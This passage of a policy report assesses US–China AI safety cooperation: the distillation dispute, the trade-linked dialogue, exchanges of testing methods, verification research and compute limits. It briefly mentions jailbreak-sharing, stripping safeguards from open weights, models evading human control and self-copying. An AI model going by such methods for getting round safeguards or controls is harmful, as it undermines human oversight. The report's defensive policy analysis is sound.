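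### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the answers a stronger model gives to a large number of questions. Companies routinely do this with their own systems to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, restrict in their terms of use.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The accusation came less than two weeks before the first AI dialogue under the trade talks.

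Chinese officials had reportedly already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) also reports that an American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three spoke anonymously, and each side's version suits its interests, since the American one implies that China can't keep up on its own.

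China is right that distillation is a standard technique and legal in itself. But this doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts, if Anthropic's figures are correct. The complaint also doesn't show that Chinese developers would be far behind without distillation, because they publish original research that American companies use.

The dispute makes it awkward for the two countries to test each other's models. Testing a model for dangerous abilities and distilling it both involve sending it thousands of questions and recording the replies, so a company trying to block distillation will be wary of foreign testers. The two governments could still exchange tests and let each country run them on its own models. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting with technical information that is not sensitive, and has warned that distrust could slow even this.

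### What each side has ruled out

Both governments say that humans must stay in control of AI, but they disagree about what rules that requires. Two days before Xi arrived at the White House, Trump told the UN that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. After the summit, Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

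Kratsios's objection leaves room for an agreement between two governments that creates no international body. Trump has gone further. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he said that he opposed "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI" and would not allow them. As long as he holds that position, a shared limit on capabilities is ruled out. A warning channel and an exchange of testing methods would be compatible with what he said.

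Xi has asked for more cooperation. In Washington he said that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", and in Shenzhen he called for closer coordination to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". China's foreign ministry had already called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported. These statements are easy for Beijing to make, because China is behind in chips and would gain if the two countries shared more and guarded less against each other, and Xi has offered no access to Chinese laboratories in return.

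According to China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi warned Trump directly after his remarks on AI to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and "avoid major disruptions" to relations. He did not link the two subjects, but China suspended other talks in 2022 and 2024 because of disputes over Taiwan, and it has given no assurance that the AI dialogue or the incident channel would be exempt.

### AI at the trade table

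The officials who met in Geneva specialised in security and diplomacy, but the two governments' economic negotiators have led the AI dialogue since September 2026. The list of summit results published by China's foreign ministry separates the dialogue from the trade talks. But Bessent remains the main American spokesman for the dialogue, and neither government has announced that another ministry will take over.

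Attaching the AI dialogue to trade has clear benefits. He Lifeng, a vice premier, is far senior to the department head who went to Geneva, and Bessent speaks to Trump directly. The two men also meet often, because both countries need the trade talks to continue. American companies depend on Chinese rare earths (metals used in motors, electronics and weapons), and Chinese exporters depend on American customers. In the crises of 2022 and 2025, the governments mostly kept what both sides needed, so the link to trade might give the AI dialogue some protection.

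The two governments kept meeting during the trade dispute of autumn 2025. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China replied on 9 October with broad controls on rare earth exports, and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. Bessent and He met in Kuala Lumpur just over two weeks later, and the presidents met on 30 October. By contrast, when China called off the maritime safety talks in 2022, they did not resume for 20 months.

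The end of that quarrel is less encouraging. Each government suspended its new measures for a year, so Washington gave up an export control to get rare earths. Beijing therefore has good reason to think it can get technology restrictions lifted by bargaining. If the Americans come to value the AI dialogue, the same Chinese negotiators will also want chips, and could ask for them in return for continuing it. China did much the same in 2023, when it used police work against fentanyl to get a forensic institute removed from a blacklist.

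The Treasury is also an odd place for technical work. It has no laboratory that tests models, and its secretary has described AI mainly as a race. In June Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A negotiator who believes this can still want a warning system, as American admirals did with the Soviet navy. But he is less likely to share a method for making models more reliable, because it would help the competitor he most fears.

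Placing AI under trade is therefore probably good for getting talks started but bad for the incident channel. Talks about testing can wait two weeks while ministers argue about tariffs, but a warning can't. During a dispute over chips, each side would also be quickest to mistake an accident in the other's systems for an attack. The hotline between the Indian and Pakistani armies worked in May 2025, after their governments had stopped trading, because it did not depend on their trade ministries. The American and Chinese governments could begin AI talks among their economic officials and still assign the incident channel to staff who are on duty day and night.

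## Proposals for AI safety cooperation, tested against the record

The incident channel is the only AI safety mechanism that Washington and Beijing have promised to build. Researchers in both countries have proposed more, from regular meetings of scientists to a treaty with inspectors. The five questions about need, exposure, checking, temptation to suspend and day-to-day management apply to each proposal.

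### Expert dialogues and a shared vocabulary

American and Chinese experts have discussed AI and national security since October 2019, when the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a regular dialogue. There have been twelve rounds, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations. Private foundations pay for the meetings, so neither government can end them by cutting a budget. Leading scientists have also met five times since October 2023 in a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants from both countries agreed on red lines for AI, including one against systems that copy themselves autonomously.

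The Brookings–Tsinghua group also publishes a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. This helps because the two countries often use the same words for different things. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 policy and company documents, 30 of them Chinese, in the original languages. It describes tests for dangerous chemistry in both countries. But a Chinese institute with government ties listed hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, while American officials wanted to know whether a model made weapons easier to build than the internet already does. American and Chinese negotiators could therefore agree to exchange tests for chemical risks and later find that the tests measured different dangers.

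The researchers graded how closely the two sets of documents matched on each topic.

| Match | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users kept in the dark about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; models that nobody can interpret | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
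| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; pilot projects |

The match is strongest on reliability, where cooperation matters least because each government would want reliable AI even if the other country did not exist. It is weaker on dangerous capabilities, which can hurt people across a border.

The comparison is also dated. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. They did not formally measure how often two readers would assign the same grade. The table is best read as a list of subjects on which talks could start.

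Neither government would lose much if the expert dialogues stopped, so threatening to end them gives neither side leverage. This protects the dialogues, but it also means that no minister will fight to keep them. They require no verification. Because foundations pay for the meetings, a government can't formally suspend them, though it can refuse visas or keep its own scientists at home.

The dialogues expose little as long as the talk stays general, but even general talk reveals something. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials support the official AI talks partly because they offer a view of China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese security officials can also read about this motive, and may decide to send people who know less.

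Li goes further and claims that research cooperation "intensified" while cooperation between the governments collapsed. Government cooperation did collapse for a time, since two years passed between the Geneva talks and Trump's visit to Beijing without another official round on AI. But the evidence that research cooperation grew is thin. The essay lists meetings without counting them year by year, and its sources for the twelve Brookings–Tsinghua rounds date from 2024, so they can't show what happened after Trump returned to office. The scientists held three of their five meetings before his return, which suggests a steady pace at best.

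Joint papers would be a better measure. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety. But they left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their figures stop before the period in question. Across science as a whole, Peng found collaboration between the two countries at a historic low in 2026. Xiao, whose Tsinghua centre co-hosts the Brookings dialogue, has reason to praise it, but *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) claims only that such meetings "have continued quietly", which the evidence supports.

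Li also concedes that the research rarely reaches policymakers. In Washington, the people who attend these dialogues and the people who brief Congress on China work in largely separate circles. Chinese institutions are closer to the state, which gives them more influence at home but leaves foreign colleagues unsure whose opinions they are hearing.

### Exchanging ways to test models

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The two would also warn each other about new threats and share approaches to testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary.

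Sheehan's proposal doesn't require either government to trust the other. If Chinese officials say they take some risk "very seriously", the Americans can't simply believe them, but a few hours of detailed questions will often show whether anyone on the Chinese side has worked on it. Without such talks, leaders in both capitals are likely to assume the other side is ignoring safety in order to win, and to feel more pressure to do the same.

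Bucknall and colleagues identified four risks of rivals doing AI safety research together. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in ways that neither side wants. It could help the rival more than it helps the country that shares. It could reveal secrets about something other than AI, for example if researchers have to describe a power grid to test whether a model could attack it. And it could give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in software that both sides use. They then assessed four areas of research for these risks.

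| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Other secrets revealed | Openings for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely for most | Avoidable | Chip designs, data centre security | A hidden flaw that lets a cheat pass |
| Shared protocols | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Little, if the subject is chosen well | None directly, though states may push rules that favour their own firms |
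| Shared software and computers | Possible, probably small | Possible, but easier to notice | Depends on the project | Tampering, or use of the computers for something else |
| Evaluation methods | Indirect | Yes, through tricks that draw out a model's full ability | Yes, for weapons and cyberattacks | Some, in joint tests |

They judged verification research and protocols easier to cooperate on than the other two. Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or criteria for when a model is too dangerous to release. Writing one mostly means recording what both sides already know, so there is little to steal. A shared definition of an incident would be useful immediately because the planned warning channel lacks one.

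Their study covers only the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits for later work. This omission matters especially for protocols, because a subject can be safe to discuss when nobody learns much from it.

Evaluations are harder because a tester has to find out the most a model can do. Researchers discovered early on that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their answers. Evaluators needed this trick to avoid underestimating a model, and developers later built it into their products. Someone could likewise use a good set of test questions about cyberattacks to train a model to be better at carrying them out.

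RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) goes further and advises Washington to avoid technical subjects where it can. It gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce the kind of answers that people rate highly. Developers can use this method to make a model honest or to make it loyal to the Communist Party. Research into what happens inside models has also inspired more efficient designs, which are most useful to developers who are short of chips. RAND prefers subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. China has more practical experience with incident reporting, because all three of its AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

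Its most interesting objection is that safety measures can encourage people to take more risks, just as better seatbelts and brakes let people drive faster. American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its warheads at higher readiness if they had better locks. A Chinese general who trusted AI more would likewise use it in more weapons, perhaps before it was reliable enough. Kennedy's renewed shipments of warheads to Europe showed that this effect is real. But the objection applies equally to American research on the safety of American systems, which hardly anyone in Washington wants to stop.

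RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably find most of the same methods themselves, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter. How much it matters depends on the method. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique makes models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States should want even its adversaries to adopt it. But nobody knows these percentages in advance. Training models on human feedback, for example, came partly out of safety research and then helped turn language models into commercial products.

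RAND also makes the doubtful claim that earlier contact between experts helped the United States share warhead locks with the Soviet Union. That account fits the Russian laboratories of the 1990s, but in 1962 an American official shared the locks through a public speech. Washington could share simple testing methods the same way. Publishing a method requires nothing in return, so no president would look foolish if Beijing stayed silent, and nobody could suspend it later.

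Formal exchanges would be more fragile because each country could do without them. The trade might still be fairly even, since American laboratories know more about testing frontier models and China has years of experience registering and regulating them. Test results would be more sensitive than methods because of the chip controls, and each side would have to run the shared tests at home and report the results honestly because of the distillation dispute.

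Beijing could cancel such an exchange over Taiwan and lose almost nothing, as it did with the nuclear talks in 2024. The exchange would be more likely to survive if technical bodies ran it in small, regular meetings. The United States has the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. China has a network of research institutes, formed in February 2025, which Li's essay describes as close to the state.

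### Defence against criminals and terrorists

Governments cooperate more easily against a third party. Xiao expects advanced AI to make cyberattacks and the harmful use of biology easier, perhaps until small groups or individuals can do what once took a state laboratory. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, has argued that the United States and China could jointly test models by trying to make them misbehave, and report incidents to each other, even if their laws differ.

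Earlier cooperation against third parties had mixed results. The nuclear security centre near Beijing worked well until relations worsened, while China stopped joint police work against fentanyl in 2022. Both governments feared nuclear terrorism, whereas fentanyl was mainly killing Americans. Joint defence would therefore hold up best against dangers that threaten both countries about equally.

An engineered epidemic meets that condition, since it would reach both countries within weeks. Cyberattacks are a worse subject for cooperation because each government accuses the other of running hackers. American investigators who shared what they knew about a break-in might be informing the government that sponsored it.

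Cooperation on biology could start with modest steps. Companies in both countries make DNA to order, and the two governments could compare the warning signs of a suspicious buyer. They could also tell each other about new ways of getting past an AI model's safeguards, since a method that works on one company's model often works on others. Neither step requires anyone to describe a weapon, and officials would have to be strict about keeping such descriptions out, as the Soviet smallpox weapons show. Warning each other about a particular plot would be more delicate, since a warning could reveal how the sender had learned of it.

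Each side can do some of the checking itself. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so Americans can download a model and test whether it will help with a pathogen. American companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers, so Chinese testers can examine them less thoroughly.

Publishing weights also creates the hardest problem for joint defence. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and no government can recall the copies. If a future Chinese model could really help terrorists, Washington would want Beijing to stop its release, and Beijing would see that as an attack on a strategy that has won its companies users worldwide. The same dispute would arise in reverse if an American company released such a model.

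Police and health agencies would probably run this work, as they ran the cooperation on drugs and epidemics. Their leaders would decide whether it continued, so the partners should choose threats that worry Beijing at least as much as Washington.

### Joint research on verification

Researchers working on verification look for ways to confirm claims about an AI system or the computers behind it. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish this from evaluation, in which someone might try to find out what data a developer used to train a model. A verifier starts with the model and a dataset the developer has named, and tries to confirm or refute the claim that the model was trained on that dataset.

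The distinction explains why they think rivals could work on it together. A better way to measure how much compute a training run used does not make the model smarter. The two sides can also limit the check to facts they have agreed to share, as the Open Skies Treaty did. Its members flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory using only certified cameras and sensors with a fixed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others could see.

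Researchers are studying several methods of verification. Chips could carry tamper-resistant hardware that records how much work they do. A developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training, and an inspector could rerun a randomly chosen stretch to see whether the result matched. Cryptographers are working on proofs that would let a developer show that it had trained a model in a certain way without handing over the model. Bucknall and colleagues describe the hardware methods as at an early stage and recommend backing them up with spot checks on particular chip shipments.

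The danger they consider most specific to this work is a hidden flaw in the tool itself. If Chinese and American engineers build a meter together, one side might plant a weakness that lets it cheat and still pass. The remedy is to do the work in public and pay outsiders to find flaws. Both the remedy and the danger have precedents in encryption. Cryptographers around the world attacked the candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard in an open competition, and most of the world came to trust the winner. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the US National Security Agency had planted a weakness in another standard, for generating random numbers.

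The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Bucknall and colleagues also mention, is a better precedent for rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed for years about how to measure a blast from outside. In August and September 1988, each let the other's scientists put instruments at its own test site and measure an explosion. The 1974 treaty took effect in 1990.

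In 1988, though, both governments wanted the treaty. Trump has said he opposes strong controls on AI, so engineers today would be preparing for an agreement that Washington does not want. Neither country would lose anything soon if the work stopped, so few people oppose it or defend it. The work is valuable because nobody could build these tools quickly if governments changed their minds after an accident.

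The work would expose more sensitive information than a protocol would. Inspectors in a working data centre could learn how its security operates, and hardware meters may require detailed knowledge of a country's chips. Researchers could avoid much of this exposure by using a small shared cluster of ordinary chips instead of real sites. RAND's advice to avoid technical subjects would rule the project out, but that advice suits research that improves models more than research that only measures the resources they used.

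The governments may have trouble running it because their narrowed science agreement may not cover it. Universities could do the work instead, and a third country could host it. A 2025 conference in Singapore produced a list of AI safety research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries.

### What inspectors could count

A treaty limiting AI itself would need something to count, and the usual candidates are chips, data centres and the number of operations used to train one model. Chips are the easiest starting point because a large cluster of them gives off heat that can be detected.

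Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI, show how much an outsider can learn about a data centre from commercial satellite pictures. They identified the cooling units on the roofs of Huawei's data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and used the units' type, size and number to estimate how much heat they could remove. From this they estimated that the computers in four buildings could use about 286 megawatts of electrical power. They left out part of the campus because its roofs had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Water vapour over one tower and the blurred colours of moving fans suggested that buildings were in use. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the buildings held.

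Cottier and Bye estimate that about 81,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, are in operation, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom. Satellites could count missile silos almost exactly in 1972, but a treaty that capped data centres based on views of their rooftops would lead to constant disputes. However, Cottier and Bye had no help from Huawei. If Beijing declared its chips and let inspectors count the racks at a few sites each year, as the New START treaty did with warheads, the range would shrink a great deal.

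A count of buildings would still miss computers that a country rents abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese users will have access to foreign cloud computing equal to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger, so an agreement would also need rules for cloud companies.

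Nobody can tell from the outside of a data centre whether its chips are training new models or answering users' questions, because the same machines do both. A ban on large training runs would be easier to police than a ceiling, as the INF Treaty's ban on missiles was. But data centres would keep running during a pause, so inspectors would need to examine what the chips were computing.

### Why a compute limit may miss

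Proposals for limits often set a threshold for the number of operations used to train a model, commonly 10^26. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). These figures cast doubt on the threshold, and McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for regulating large developers.

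backslashN (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that most proposed agreements rely on watching large clusters of chips, and that clusters too small to watch may soon be enough to train advanced models. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more compute than the threshold. If so, the threshold would catch some of the right models today. It would still miss others near the frontier, and more of them each year as algorithms improve.

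Lowering the threshold makes checking harder. The table assumes that an H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best and a third of that in practice. The power figures use the ratio in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which lists 170 megawatts for the chips now operating there.

| Operations in one training run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Power they would draw | Time on all of Horinger's chips |
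|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 95,000 | 200 megawatts | 14 months |
| 10^26 | 9,500 | 20 megawatts | 6 weeks |
| 10^25 | 950 | 2 megawatts | 4 days |

A secret training run at 10^26 would need a fair-sized data centre, but one at 10^25 would draw about as much electricity as a large office building, leaving little for satellites to detect. Training a model can also take far less time than building a missile silo. If Horinger could train a model at the 10^26 limit in six weeks, inspectors who came twice a year might arrive after the run was over. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, the faster a cheater can succeed, the more checking an agreement needs.

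Some researchers would rather limit what a model can do, or a closer measure of it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A perplexity of 4 means the model is about as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among four equally likely ones, so a lower number means a better model. Companies would agree not to go below a set perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

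Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but listed drawbacks. The measure is easy to game, and it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a limit would push companies to do more of it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that openly published models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models did overall. If that held for the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts anyone can know, a cap would at most halve the pace. Between rival states, a government could also show inspectors a weaker model than the one it was using.

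A treaty could also limit the chips that companies use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In that model, halving the compute for experiments slows progress by only about 27 percent, and halving the pace would require cutting compute by nearly 80 percent. Experiments are also spread across many small jobs, which are harder to find than one huge training run.

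Even a perfect limit on training would not fully determine what a model can do. The British government's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute while they work. A state could stay under the limit and recover much of the missing ability by running its models for longer.

The quantities easiest to see from outside have therefore become a weaker guide to how dangerous a model is, and better guides require access that rivals have rarely given each other.

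### Why equal limits are hard to agree

If the two governments solved the measurement problem and capped each country's total computing power, they would still have to choose a number. Cottier and Bye estimate that SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about fourteen times the capacity of Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, also from Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

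With gaps of that size, an equal cap near China's present level would make the United States switch off most of its machines. An equal cap near the American level would restrain only the United States, since China could build for years without reaching it. A freeze would preserve the American lead and require China to give up its chance to catch up, as Japan did when it accepted limits on battleships that it later renounced.

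An equal limit on each training run avoids the comparison, because China can also reach 10^26 operations. The governments might agree on this limit more easily, but it is the one Anthropic's figures undermine most.

A pause would raise the fear that one side is playing for time. The country that is behind could use the pause to study published methods, continue training runs too small to detect, and build more chips. Talks alone give less reason for this fear. The official AI meetings since 2023 did not stop Washington from tightening its chip controls or American companies from releasing models.

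The value either government sees in limits depends on how much it fears the technology. If both leaders believed that an uncontrolled AI system could do as much damage to their countries as a nuclear war, the benefit of an agreement would be enormous and, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, could justify a lot of intrusive checking. Trump and Xi have not spoken or acted as if they believe this. Checking limits would also expose far more than any of the other proposals, including the number, location and protection of a country's best computers.

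Governments might be less tempted to suspend a limit on AI training than a dialogue. A government that resumed forbidden training to protest about Taiwan would invite its rival to do the same and would look reckless to other countries. Inspections are easier to stop, as Russia showed with New START. If inspections of AI chips stopped, the rival would soon be guessing how many there were, because satellites are worse at counting chips than missiles. The checks would need a permanent staff of inspectors, who in the United States would be inspecting private companies. The prospect of such inspections helped to defeat a draft inspection system for biological weapons in 2001.

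### Cooperation in the shadow of chip controls

Seen from Beijing, all of these proposals come from a country that is trying to keep China short of chips. Xiao complains that Washington increasingly frames export controls and investment restrictions as matters of national security, and asks it not to view every part of AI governance through "technological containment". In the undated essay *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao still favours small practical steps, including exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises that rehearse an AI failure, and a way to communicate about incidents whose cause is unclear. The controls therefore make cooperation harder for Chinese experts to defend at home, though they can still support it.

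Sheehan thinks AI safety and chips must be kept separate. If China offers to do more on safety in return for chips, he argues, it will do the work half-heartedly, and Washington should reject the offer. This is sound advice for exchanges about testing, where a country that understands the danger needs nothing in return for reducing it. It also guards against another bargain like the 2023 one over fentanyl.

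The separation isn't possible for a limit on compute, because that is an agreement about chips. China would have to declare how many it has, of what kind and where. It would have to include any Nvidia chips that had entered the country in breach of American controls, or omit them and risk being caught by inspectors. American officials now lack much of this information. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without something like the rules that make banks identify their customers. A declaration written for a safety treaty would give American officials some of the missing information, which they could use to tighten the controls. Washington could promise not to do this, but Beijing would have no way to check.
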